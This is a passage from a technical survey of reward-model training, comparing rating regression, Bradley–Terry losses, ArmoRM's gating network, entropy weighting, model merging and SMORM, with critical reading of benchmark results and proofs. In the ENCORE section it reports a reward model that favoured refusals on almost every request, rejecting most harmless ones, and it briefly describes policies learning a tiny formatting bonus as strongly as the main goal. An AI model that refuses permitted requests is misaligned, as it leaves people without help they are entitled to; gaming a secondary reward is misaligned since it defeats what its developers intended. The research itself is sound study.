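All these differences are small. Given the number of questions in each category, the sampling error of an overall score is roughly half a point. The team also tried three learning rates for each method, tested up to four saved versions of the model from each run on RewardBench, and published the best result. Differences between models are a little more reliable than the sampling error suggests, because all of them answered the same questions, but a lead of 0.3 points is not meaningful.

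Training on the other four attributes did not raise accuracy. The five-attribute model scored 0.6 points below the helpfulness-only model, even though it had an advantage because the team searched for the best weights for combining its five scores on RewardBench itself. The search covered about 4 million combinations, with 21 possible weights for each attribute, including one that used the helpfulness score alone.

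The annotators' written reasons for their preferences suggest an explanation. A language model classified 78 percent of these reasons as discussing helpfulness and 61 percent as discussing correctness, compared with 30 percent for coherence, 24 percent for verbosity and 8 percent for complexity. Correctness ratings nearly duplicate helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, so a helpfulness score already covers most of what decides a preference.

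A developer who only wants an accurate overall score might therefore pay for one rating per answer instead of five. This could work less well than the table suggests, because the annotators who produced these helpfulness ratings also had to think about the other four attributes. Separate scores also have other advantages that RewardBench doesn't measure.

The helpfulness regression model had an accuracy of 93.0. When the team continued training it on preferences, the scaled loss raised accuracy to 93.7, while the plain and margin losses brought no improvement.

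The gain seems to come from new information in the preferences, since a second stage trained on pairs derived from the helpfulness ratings reached only 92.9. The order of the stages also matters, as Bradley–Terry training followed by regression gave 92.2. The Bradley–Terry scores ranged from about −35 to 5, but the regression stage has to predict ratings from 0 to 4, so it began with very large errors.

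The team gained the last 0.4 points by extrapolation, moving the network's weights further in the direction they had changed during the Bradley–Terry stage. The resulting score of 94.1 was the highest on the RewardBench leaderboard on 1 October 2024. However, the team tried almost 30 step sizes. If it judged them on RewardBench, as it did the saved versions of each model, luck could explain the whole 0.4-point gain.

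The written reasons themselves were less useful as training data. A model trained to write a reason before naming the better answer scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for one trained only to name the better answer. Both models read the two answers side by side, which Wang and colleagues think is harder than scoring each answer separately.

### Why other experiments disagree

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, repeated the comparison with 40 smaller language models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. They used the same ratings and preferences, but only the plain Bradley–Terry loss. Regression on five attributes scored higher with 37 of the 40 models, often by a wide margin. The table shows RewardBench scores for six of them.

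| Backbone | Regression | Plain Bradley–Terry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 59.0 | 61.6 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 78.6 | 66.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 86.5 | 76.1 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 83.2 | 68.7 | 14.5 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 88.1 | 72.3 | 15.8 |
| Falcon3, 10B | 85.9 | 57.7 | 28.2 |

Ahrabian and colleagues say that the difference is much smaller for stronger models and might disappear at 70 billion parameters, as in the NVIDIA experiment. Their results don't show this trend. The difference ranges from 10 to 28 points for the three backbones with the highest regression scores, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon3 10B. Most of the small differences are in models below 3 billion parameters, where neither loss worked well.

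Many of the Bradley–Terry models seem to have barely trained. On chat, the easiest category, Falcon3 10B scored 95.5 after regression but only 53.1 after Bradley–Terry training, which is close to guessing. Ahrabian and colleagues report that the Bradley–Terry runs were unstable and prone to overfitting. The runs were also short, since one pass through 6,766 pairs in batches of 64 gives only about 106 weight updates. The regression models made two passes through about 20,000 answers, which gives around 600 updates, each based on five ratings per answer.

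The number of updates can't be the whole explanation, though. NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model scored 91.5 with the same loss and the same pairs after only about 53 updates, since its batches were twice as large. A larger language model probably represents the differences between good and bad answers well enough to learn from a few thousand preferences which answers to score higher.

More data can make up for a smaller backbone. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B with the plain Bradley–Terry loss on about 80,000 pairs selected from public datasets, and the model scored 92.5 on RewardBench. Ahrabian and colleagues had got 68.7 with the same backbone and loss on the HelpSteer2 preferences. The Skywork pairs include much more mathematics, code and safety, which RewardBench tests heavily. Some of their prompts also overlapped with the benchmark, but the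 score rose to 93.1 after the team removed most of the overlap. Regression is therefore the safer choice for a small backbone and a few thousand pairs, but the 40-model study doesn't show that preferences are less informative in general.

The Skywork team also compared the plain Bradley–Terry loss with seven alternatives, using Gemma 2 27B and the same 80,000 pairs.

| Training loss | Difference from plain Bradley–Terry | RewardBench |
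|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | none | 93.8 |
| With temperature | divides every score gap by a constant | 93.7 |
| Focal | gives more weight to pairs that the model finds hard | 93.6 |
| Focal with penalty | also discourages near-ties | 93.4 |
| Hinge | ignores a pair once its gap reaches a fixed size | 93.3 |
| Tempered log | changes the curve of the logarithm | 92.9 |
| Margin squared error | aims for the same gap in every pair | 92.3 |
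| Cross-entropy | pushes chosen answers above 0 and rejected ones below 0 | 87.6 |

The plain loss came first, although its lead over the next few is too small to be meaningful. This fits NVIDIA's results, because none of the seven alternatives uses the strength of individual preferences. They change how the loss responds to a label that records only which answer won. The scaled loss also used the annotators' judgement of how much better the winner was.

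The cross-entropy loss relies on a common zero point for all prompts, which pairwise preference labels don't provide. Using it lowered accuracy on Chat from 95.8 to 74.9.

About 73 percent of the Skywork pairs could have had labels for preference strength. The multi-objective reward model ArmoRM had scored five answers to each prompt in this group, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected answers. The difference between the two scores is an estimate of preference strength, but Liu and colleagues report no test of a loss that uses it.

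### Strength from agreement between annotators

A reward model can learn how strong a preference is even if annotators don't state it. If all four annotators prefer answer A, the difference in quality is probably larger than if only three do. *ResponseRank* proposes a training loss that ranks pairs from strongest to weakest preference and uses this order as an extra label.

The method puts several pairs in a list and adds an item with a fixed score of 0 at the end. Let s be the gap between the scores of the preferred answer and the other answer. For a list of two pairs, where annotators agree more about pair 1 than about pair 2, the loss is

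loss = −log [ e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) ] − log [ e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1) ]

The 1 in each denominator is e^0, from the fixed item. The formula treats the ranking as a series of choices in which pair 1 must rank above everything else on the list, and then pair 2 must rank above the fixed item. The last term is the plain Bradley–Terry loss for pair 2, and a list with only one pair gives the plain loss exactly.

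Suppose the reward model gives pair 1 a gap of 1.6 and pair 2 a gap of 0.8. The loss is 0.87. If the gaps are swapped, the loss rises to 1.49, because the model now predicts a larger difference where annotators agreed less. The plain Bradley–Terry loss adds up to 0.56 in both cases.

The loss uses only the order of the pairs, so developers don't have to decide how large a gap each level of agreement should produce. They can also restrict each list to comparable pairs. For example, response time may indicate how strong a preference is, since people tend to decide faster when the choice is clear, but some people are slower at everything. Ranking each annotator's pairs separately removes the effect of this difference.

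The language-model experiments used MultiPref, which has four judgements per pair, and averaged the results of 30 runs. Ranking by agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over plain Bradley–Terry training, and it matched that baseline with about 30 percent fewer pairs. Ranking by whether annotators called a preference slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time didn't help, possibly because the recorded time included answering other questions.

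The agreement method needs about 30 percent fewer pairs than the plain loss but more judgements, because it uses all four annotators' judgements for each pair, while the plain model trained on one chosen at random. Where the plain loss needs 1,000 pairs and 1,000 judgements, the agreement method needs about 700 pairs and 2,800 judgements. Some of the gain may come from consulting more people. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the majority vote of the four annotators would help to separate this effect from the benefit of measuring agreement, but the main comparison doesn't include one. The method makes most sense for datasets that already have several annotators per pair, such as HelpSteer2.

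The weak result for stated strength can be consistent with the success of the scaled loss at NVIDIA, because NVIDIA's strengths are averages, usually over three annotators. The average of three judgements rounds to 3 ("much better") only if at least two annotators choose 3 and the other chooses 2 or more. A strong label in HelpSteer2-Preference therefore reflects agreement as well as strength, whereas a label in MultiPref is one person's choice between two levels.

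### Predicting a probability for each rating

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) changes both the reward model's loss and its output. The model predicts a probability for each rating from 1 to 9 instead of a single score. It needs no new head, because the method gives the language model the prompt and the answer, takes its next-token probabilities for the digits 1 to 9, and rescales them to sum to 1.

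Training still uses pairwise preferences. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rating drawn at random for the chosen answer is higher than one drawn for the rejected answer:

P(chosen wins) = Σ P(chosen rating = s) · P(rejected rating < s), summed over s from 1 to 9

A smaller scale from 1 to 3 shows how this works.

| Answer | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
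| Chosen | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Rejected | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

The chosen answer wins with a rating of 2 if the rejected answer gets 1, and with a rating of 3 if the rejected answer gets 1 or 2. The probability of a win is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.57, and the loss is 0.56. Ties, which have a probability of 0.30, don't count as wins, so training moves the two distributions apart. After training, the average rating is the answer's score. The spread of the distribution also indicates uncertainty, which a single score can't show.

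Preferences alone still don't determine the scale, because the loss stays the same if both distributions move up by one rating and remain within the limits. But the language model was already trained on ordinary text containing many ratings, and it probably associates high numbers with good answers. In a test on 100 good and 100 bad answers selected by experts, a 32-billion-parameter model trained only on preferences generally rated the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5.

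Another technique, region flooding, fixes the scale with coarse quality labels. Bad answers should be rated 1 to 3, normal answers 4 to 6 and good answers 7 to 9. Suppose the chosen answer is good and the rejected one is normal. If training only maximises the probability that both ratings fall in their ranges, a 7 for the chosen answer counts as much as a 9, and there is no reason to separate the answers further. Region flooding extends the permitted combinations into a triangle, which gives training a reason to raise the chosen answer's rating and lower the rejected answer's. With region flooding, the scores of the 100 good answers moved towards 7 to 9 and those of the bad answers towards 1 to 3.

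The paper reports improvements of 2.9 to 7.4 percent over earlier reward models, but those models had different backbones and training data. On the same 32-billion-parameter backbone, the ordinal loss beat the plain Bradley–Terry loss by 1.1 to 2.1 percent across the benchmarks. Region flooding added 1.1 to 2.1 points on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of questions with checkable answers, but lowered the RewardBench score at all four model sizes, from 91.3 to 88.9 at 32 billion parameters. The paper attributes this to noise in the quality labels, which came from an AI system with some human correction.

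A role-play experiment used 31,000 training examples with more careful human labels. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these examples alone, and then on these examples mixed with an equal amount of general preference data without quality labels. Each score below is the average of four measures of how well the model identifies good and bad answers.

| Training loss | Role-play data only | With general data |
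|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Ordinal | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal with region flooding | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Region flooding gains more from the quality labels than the margin loss does, by 1.2 points on role-play data alone and 2.3 points on the mixture. The ordinal loss without quality labels does about as well as the margin loss with them. Adding general preferences improves every method, including region flooding, which uses quality labels for the pairs that have them and the ordinal loss for the rest. Region flooding on the mixture produced the best result in the experiment, even though only half of the data had a coarse rating.

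## Pooling partly rated datasets and combining the scores

No public dataset rates a large number of answers on every attribute a developer might want, but many rate a few attributes each, so one response is to pool them. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) combined eight datasets to train ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scores 19 attributes separately.

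| Dataset | Samples | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | one overall score |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | complexity, style, explanation, instruction following and readability of code |
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | safe or unsafe |
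| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | a judge model's score |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | instruction following, shared with UltraFeedback |

The pool has about 585,000 samples. Rating all of them on all 19 attributes would take 11.1 million ratings, and the pool contains about 1.9 million, or 17 percent of that number. Language models produced the 88 percent of existing ratings that come from UltraFeedback, Prometheus and CodeUltraFeedback, and people produced the 9 percent that come from HelpSteer.

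### Training on incomplete ratings

HelpSteer's ratings run from 0 to 4 and UltraFeedback's from 1 to 10, while BeaverTails only labels answers as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues converted all of these to a scale from 0 to 1. They kept similar attributes separate, such as HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness, because different judges had rated them under different guidelines.

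The training loss skips the missing ratings:

loss = Σ mₖ · (predicted ratingₖ − actual ratingₖ)²

The sum runs over the 19 attributes, and mₖ is 1 if the answer has a rating for attribute k and 0 if it doesn't. For a BeaverTails answer, only the safety error counts. Replacing the missing ratings with zeros would train the reward model to treat every BeaverTails answer as unhelpful.

With this loss, an UltraFeedback answer contributes five errors and a BeaverTails answer only one, so the largest and most fully rated datasets can dominate training. *UrgentMOS* (2026), a paper on scoring the quality of speech recordings, addresses this by averaging the errors within each attribute before averaging across attributes. A rare attribute then counts about as much as a common one in any training batch that contains both.

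ArmoRM doesn't need this correction. The team froze the backbone and trained only the head, where each attribute has its own row of weights. Minimising the loss therefore amounts to fitting 19 separate linear regressions, each on the answers rated for that attribute. After saving the backbone's output vectors, the team could fit the regressions on a CPU.

Ratings for one attribute therefore don't improve the score for another. UltraFeedback's 240,000 truthfulness ratings have no effect on ArmoRM's correctness score, which depends on HelpSteer's 35,000 ratings. Pooling gave ArmoRM more kinds of score without making the individual scores more accurate. The attributes share only the backbone, which came from FsfairX, a single-score reward model already trained on pairwise preferences.

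### Removing the effect of length

Most of ArmoRM's scores rise with verbosity, so any weighted average of them would tend to favour long answers. To prevent this, ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

adjusted scoreₖ = scoreₖ − λₖ · verbosity score

The team chose each λₖ so that the adjusted score has no correlation with verbosity across the answers in UltraFeedback. Suppose correctness and verbosity scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.4. Then λ is 0.4, and an answer with a verbosity score 0.5 higher than another's needs a correctness score 0.2 higher to draw level. (ArmoRM uses rank correlation, for which λ has no such simple formula.)

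A single λ corrects for length only on average. If extra detail improves answers to history questions but worsens answers to yes-or-no questions, that λ penalises length too heavily on the history questions and too lightly on the yes-or-no questions.

### Choosing weights for each prompt

ArmoRM combines the adjusted scores with a gating network, a small network that sets the weight of each attribute for a given prompt. It has three hidden layers of 1,024 units. Its input is the backbone's vector for the last token of the prompt, and its output is 19 non-negative weights that sum to 1. The backbone already computes this vector when it processes the prompt and answer, so producing the weights takes very little extra computation.

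Training the gating network requires preferences but no ratings. The team froze the rest of the model and minimised the Bradley–Terry loss on about a million pairs from ten datasets. They also multiplied the gap between the two answers' scores in each pair by a trainable factor that started at 100, because scores between 0 and 1 produce small gaps. Without the factor, a gap of 0.02 would mean a 50.5 percent chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, whereas at the starting factor of 100 it means an 88 percent chance.

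An invented example with three attributes shows what such weights can do. One user asks how to pick the lock on a neighbour's door, and a good reward model should prefer a refusal. Another asks how to kill a frozen computer process, and the better answer gives the command but has a low safety score because it mentions killing.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Fixed weights | Prompt-dependent weights |
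|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: explains how to pick the lock | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| B: refuses | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| C: gives the command | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| D: refuses | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

The fixed weights are 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.3 each for correctness and safety. They correctly rank C above D but incorrectly rank A above B. The gating network uses weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the lock and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the process, and ranks both pairs correctly.

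Putting more fixed weight on safety wouldn't help. With the lock weights, the needless refusal D would beat C by 0.80 to 0.40. No fixed weights work for both prompts unless some are negative. To favour B, the safety weight must exceed 1.4 times the helpfulness weight plus 0.4 times the correctness weight, but to favour C, it must be less than the helpfulness weight plus a third of the correctness weight.

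### How much the gating network contributes

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original RewardBench leaderboard, compared with 83.6 for FsfairX. The largest gains were in Chat Hard, from 65.1 to 76.8, and Reasoning, from 86.4 to 97.3. Wang and colleagues credit the attribute scores and the gating network, but they didn't test ArmoRM with fixed weights. The gating network's training pairs included 80,000 on step-by-step mathematics and 50,000 on code, so some of the improvement in Reasoning may come from these pairs.

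The weights are also harder to interpret than the attribute names suggest. ArmoRM's model card, published by its developers' project RLHFlow, lists the three weights largest in magnitude for a prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful". They are code complexity at 0.199, verbosity at −0.109 (negative because of the length correction) and instruction following at 0.079.

ArmoRM learned its code complexity score only from answers about programming, so the score has no obvious meaning for a list of synonyms. The gating network gives weight to any score that helps to predict preferences, whatever its name. The attribute scores look more sensible. For one answer to this prompt, ArmoRM predicted HelpSteer ratings of 2.8 for helpfulness and 2.9 for correctness, and human raters gave it 3 for both.

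Changing weights also make it harder to study a reward model's inner workings. In a single-score reward model, the head's weights define one direction in the backbone's vector space along which the score rises. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for this kind of study, explains that ArmoRM has no such direction because its weights change with the prompt. The library can examine the 19 attribute directions separately or take their plain average, which is only an approximation.

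The same two-stage design can also combine score distributions. The reward model in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) predicts several quantiles for each attribute, such as the median, and a gating network takes their weighted averages across attributes. This gives the correct average score, but the spread is exact only if all the attributes rise and fall together. If an answer's helpfulness and safety are uncertain for unrelated reasons, the method overstates the uncertainty of the total.

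### Weights based on entropy

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose fixed weights that need no preference labels or further training. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model to rate the answers in about 70,000 preference pairs on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. They then measured how often each rule's ratings were higher for the answer that people preferred. Rules with widely spread ratings were less accurate.

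The measure of spread is entropy:

H = −Σ p(s) · log p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of answers with rating s. Across the ten rules, entropy and accuracy had a correlation of −0.93. ENCORE therefore gives each rule a weight proportional to e^(−H/2). Suppose the ratings for one rule are spread evenly over five levels, so that H is 1.61. For a second rule, 80 percent of answers have the same rating and the rest are divided evenly among the other four levels, so that H is 0.78. If these are the only two rules, the first has a weight of 0.40 and the second 0.60.

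Li and colleagues used the safety questions in RewardBench to compare several ways of combining the ten scores, with an 8-billion-parameter backbone. The table also includes a single-score model trained on the same pairs. The "Do Not Answer" column covers requests that a language model should refuse. The next two columns cover dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous.

| Method | Do Not Answer | Should refuse | Should respond | All safety questions |
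|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, Bradley–Terry | 84.5 | 99.3 | 13.6 | 66.6 |
| One rule chosen at random | 66.4 | 98.4 | 53.6 | 76.4 |
| Random weights | 81.6 | 98.4 | 65.3 | 84.2 |
| Equal weights | 79.4 | 98.0 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Gating network | 77.2 | 98.0 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Entropy weights | 91.9 | 98.1 | 72.4 | 88.5 |

The gating network beats equal weights by only 0.5 points, or about four questions out of 740. Prompt-dependent weights might matter more on a wider range of prompts, but this comparison gives little support for them. The entropy weights gain 3.0 points over equal weights, mostly on Do Not Answer. With FsfairX as the backbone, they score 83.1, compared with 77.7 for equal weights and 80.6 for random ones. Since random weights can beat equal ones by almost 3 points, part of ENCORE's advantage may be luck.

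Li and colleagues also give a proof that rules with maximum entropy receive almost no weight when training starts from weights near zero. However, the proof assumes that such a rule doesn't rate better answers higher, which high entropy doesn't imply. A rule that sorted answers perfectly into five equal groups would have the highest possible entropy on a five-point scale and still be very informative. ENCORE therefore relies on the correlation the team observed across ten safety rules, using ratings by language models.

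### When one attribute must come first

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that even a tiny weight on a secondary attribute can cause problems in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose eight answers to a difficult question are all wrong, but two are neatly formatted and earn a bonus of 0.01. After standardisation, these two each have a reward of 1.73, the same as if the bonus were 1. The policy then learns formatting as strongly as if it were the main goal.

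The proposed remedy is to multiply the scores so that the secondary one counts only if the trusted one is satisfied:

reward = P · (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

P is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and A is 1 for good formatting. With λ = 0.5, a wrong answer gets 0 regardless of formatting, a correct but badly formatted answer gets 0.67, and a correct and well-formatted one gets 1. This way of combining scores requires at least one score that developers can trust, which multi-objective reward models often lack.

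### Merging separately trained reward models

Another method combines the weights of whole networks. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained three single-score reward models for Chinese legal writing from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. One scores an answer's style, another the legal elements it covers, and the third its chain of reasoning. Each model has its own preference pairs, so no answer needs labels for all three qualities.

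To merge the reward models, the team calculated how far training had moved each one from the original language model, and added all three changes to the original:

merged weights = original + (style − original) + (elements − original) + (reasoning − original)

The merged model returns one score and takes a third as much computation to run as three separate models. In the next table, the style test measures how often a reward model picks the authentic legal text from a pair. In the other two tests, the reward model picks one of five candidate answers, and the figure is the average quality of its choices.

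| Test | No reward model | Specialist | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 50.0 | 81.8 | 69.8 |
| Legal elements | 49.6 | 66.3 | 65.8 |
| Chain of reasoning | 45.4 | 50.5 | 46.8 |

Merging preserved nearly all the benefit for legal elements, but lost more than a third of it for style and almost three quarters for reasoning. Cai and colleagues had expected the changes to combine well because their directions are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.03. But in a space with billions of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular anyway. Neural networks are also nonlinear, so changes that don't overlap can still interfere with each other's effects.

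The team gave all three changes a weight of 1, and other weights might work better. They describe combining several dimensions into one reward model as an open challenge.

### Testing the value of more attributes

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang et al.) provides the clearest evidence about pooling. It trains a new kind of head on ArmoRM's data and backbone. The head starts with 19 random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a plausible set of scores for the answer. Repeating this 32 times gives a distribution over sets of scores. As in ArmoRM, the training loss skips missing ratings.

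The final score is the plain average over all samples and attributes, with no gating network. This model averaged 66.2 on six newer tests, against 62.3 for ArmoRM and 64.3 for FsfairX. This shows that a pooled reward model can do well without a gating network, but not that equal weights are better, because the heads differ as well as the weighting.

The team then varied the training data.

| Training data | Size | RewardBench 2 | Average of six tests |
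|---|---|---|---|
| 19 attributes, all data | 569,000 answers | 65.6 | 66.2 |
| 19 attributes, half the data | 284,000 answers | 63.9 | 65.1 |
| 5 attributes, UltraFeedback only | 240,000 answers | 54.6 | not reported |
| Pairwise preferences | 273,000 pairs | 65.7 | 65.8 |

With similar amounts of data, a model trained on 19 attributes scored 9.3 points higher on RewardBench 2 than one trained on 5. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the richer set of scores. However, the larger set also draws on other datasets, which include human ratings and safety labels that UltraFeedback lacks. A fair test would train on the same answers with some attributes removed.

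The model's settings may also have contributed. The team tuned them on RewardBench 2 and reused them for the five-attribute version. The 19-attribute model drops from 65.6 to 51.3 if the head takes 50 refinement steps instead of 10, so a version with less suitable settings could easily lose several points.

Halving the data reduced performance by only 1.1 points on average, so adding ratings of the same kinds seems to improve it slowly, at least with a frozen backbone.

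With a similar number of training examples, the model trained on preferences scored slightly higher than the one trained on attribute ratings, 65.8 to 65.1. But each preference involves two answers, so the preference model trained on about 546,000 answers, almost twice as many. The preference pairs also came from a different collection. Repeating the scoring with different random numbers changed the averages by 0.1 to 0.2 points, but the team didn't repeat the training, which could change them more. The attribute model scored slightly higher on tests of correctness with checkable answers, 63.2 to 62.5.

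One result suggests that the model learned little about how attributes from different datasets relate. It scored 65.6 on RewardBench 2 when it generated all 19 scores together and 65.1 when it generated them in the groups that occur in the training data. The difference is within the test's random variation. This isn't surprising, because a relationship between HelpSteer's correctness and BeaverTails' safety is hard to learn if no answer has both ratings.

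### Problems that pooling leaves unsolved

Rescaling ratings puts two datasets on the same range, but the same score can still mean different things in each. An 8 out of 10 from GPT-4 and a 3 out of 4 from a HelpSteer annotator become nearly the same number, even if the first answer is much worse. Developers can merge similar attributes, which mixes the raters' standards, or keep them separate, as ArmoRM does, which gives neither attribute any extra data.

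Language models also differ from one another as raters. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had twelve of them score student essays and measured the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression affects the ratings of separate traits. After accounting for real differences in essay quality, the correlation between trait ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. On one set of essays, the median was 0.19 for the language models, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, so people aren't necessarily better at rating attributes separately. Ratings of five attributes from one source may therefore contain much more separate information than ratings of five from another.

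Preference data has a similar problem. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes a pool of about 800,000 pairs, much like the one used for ArmoRM's gating network. The pool combines judgements by paid annotators, reactions from Reddit users and ratings by GPT-4, and 43 percent of the pairs come from UltraFeedback. A gating network trained on such a pool learns a mixture of the standards of all three sources.

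More data can't settle a conflict between attributes either. In ENCORE's tests, the single-score model got 99.3 percent of the dangerous requests right but only 13.6 percent of the harmless ones, because it had learned to favour refusals on almost every request. Scoring the rules separately reduced this problem but didn't remove it. A gating network can choose different weights for different prompts, but it always applies the same weights for two users who send the same prompt, even if one wants a short answer and the other a thorough one.

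Most of the ratings in these pools are machine-made. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), language models rated the same answers ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the most common one. The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale, which produced many ties.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked existing datasets with an independent reward model, which often gave the higher score to the answer that UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings had ranked lower. The same happened with HelpSteer when answers were ranked by their average rating. The averaging may explain the HelpSteer disagreements, since it counts verbosity and complexity as merits. The UltraFeedback disagreements could come from errors by either GPT-4 or the reward model, and only new human judgements could show which is right.

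## Training on preferences and ratings together

ArmoRM learned from preferences and ratings in separate stages. Zhang and colleagues train on both at once with SMORM (joint single and multi-objective reward model). They aim to use plentiful preferences to improve the attribute scores and scarce ratings to improve the overall score. They released the method in July 2025 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The published version added two authors and kept the same headline accuracy figures.

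### One backbone and two heads

SMORM puts two heads on one backbone f: a single-score head with weights w and an attribute head with weights W. The training loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs plus the regression loss on rated answers:

loss = −log σ(w · [f(x, chosen) − f(x, rejected)]) + ‖W f(x′, y′) − ratings‖²

Training adjusts the backbone and both heads to reduce this sum. The rated answer y′ and its prompt x′ can come from a different dataset than the preference pair, so a developer with a small set of ratings can add any collection of preferences. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues took preference pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large preference collection. They combined 40,000 pairs with HelpSteer2 and 400,000 with UltraFeedback.

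The trained model can score an answer in three ways. The table shows the results for the two bread dough answers, using the single scores and predicted ratings from the earlier examples.

| Version | Score | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMORM-F | output of the single-score head | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| SMORM-L | mean of the attribute scores | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| SMORM-M | average of the two scores above | 2.2 | 1.3 |

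SMORM-L gives complexity and verbosity as much weight as correctness. SMORM-M's average depends on the scale of the single score, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't set. If single scores range from −35 to 5, as they did in one of NVIDIA's models, they will largely determine the average.

All three versions need only one pass through the backbone, so they use about half the computation of two separate reward models. Training on 40,000 samples took roughly 16 hours on one H100 GPU.

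### One training step

Suppose a training step uses the bread dough pair and a rated answer to an unrelated question about renewing a passport. The backbone turns all three answers into vectors. The single-score head gives A 1.2 and B 0.4, so the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.37. For the passport answer, the attribute head predicts ratings of 2.5, 3.5, 4, 1.5 and 1.5, and the annotators gave 3, 3, 4, 1 and 2. The regression loss is 1.00 and the total is 1.37. (Real steps average over batches, of 16 in these experiments.)

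The optimiser then changes each weight in the direction that reduces the total loss. Preferences affect the single-score head and ratings affect the attribute head, but both affect the backbone. Preferences can therefore improve the attribute scores only through the backbone.

A toy backbone that outputs vectors of two numbers shows how this can happen. The first number is 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, and the single-score head has weights (2, 0), so its scores are 1.2 and 0.4. The Bradley–Terry loss pushes the two vectors apart along the direction of these weights. If an update moves A's first number to 0.66 and B's to 0.14, the gap between the single scores grows from 0.8 to 1.04.

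If the attribute head's weights for helpfulness are (3, 1), the same update raises A's predicted helpfulness by 0.18 and lowers B's by 0.18, although nobody has rated either answer. If its weights for verbosity are (0, 4), the verbosity predictions do not change. Preferences therefore change an attribute score only to the extent that its weights align with those of the single-score head. If the two point in opposite directions, the preferred answer's attribute score falls.

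### A lower bound on the attribute scores

Zhang and colleagues support the method with two theorems and a lemma. Theorem 1 relates an answer's mean attribute score, r_m, to its single score, r_s:

r_m ≥ c · r_s − ε

It requires the backbone's vectors to have limited length and to vary in every direction. The attribute scores, added together, must also be at least as high on average for chosen answers as for rejected ones. The constant c then has a simple meaning:

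c = average of [r_m(chosen) − r_m(rejected)] / average of [r_s(chosen) − r_s(rejected)]

If chosen answers lead by 0.2 in mean attribute score and by 0.8 in single score, c is 0.25. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to explain why policies trained on the single score alone did about as well as policies trained on both heads. They also conclude that a strong single-score head can guide how the attribute head ranks answers.

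The inequality doesn't support the conclusion about choices, because a lower bound that rises with the single score doesn't determine which of two answers has the higher mean attribute score. With c = 0.25 and ε = 1, an answer with a single score of 4 must have a mean attribute score of at least 0, and an answer with a single score of 2 must have at least −0.5. If their mean attribute scores are 1 and 3 respectively, both conditions hold, but the two heads rank the answers in opposite orders.

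The bound is also easy to satisfy. If single scores never exceed 10 and mean attribute scores never fall below 0, the inequality holds with c = 0.25 and ε = 2.5, whatever the two heads have learned. The theorem is informative only if ε is small, but Zhang and colleagues don't estimate ε. In their proof, ε grows as the vectors vary less in their least variable direction. They note that backbones use more dimensions than the data needs, which suggests that the vectors barely vary in some directions and that ε is very large.

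Another gap in the proof is that it replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared loss whose target is a score difference of 1 for every pair. Zhang and colleagues argue that both losses give head weights that point in the same direction. This isn't true in general, though it holds under certain conditions, such as when the differences between answers' vectors are normally distributed and people's choices depend on a single weighted sum of each difference's components.

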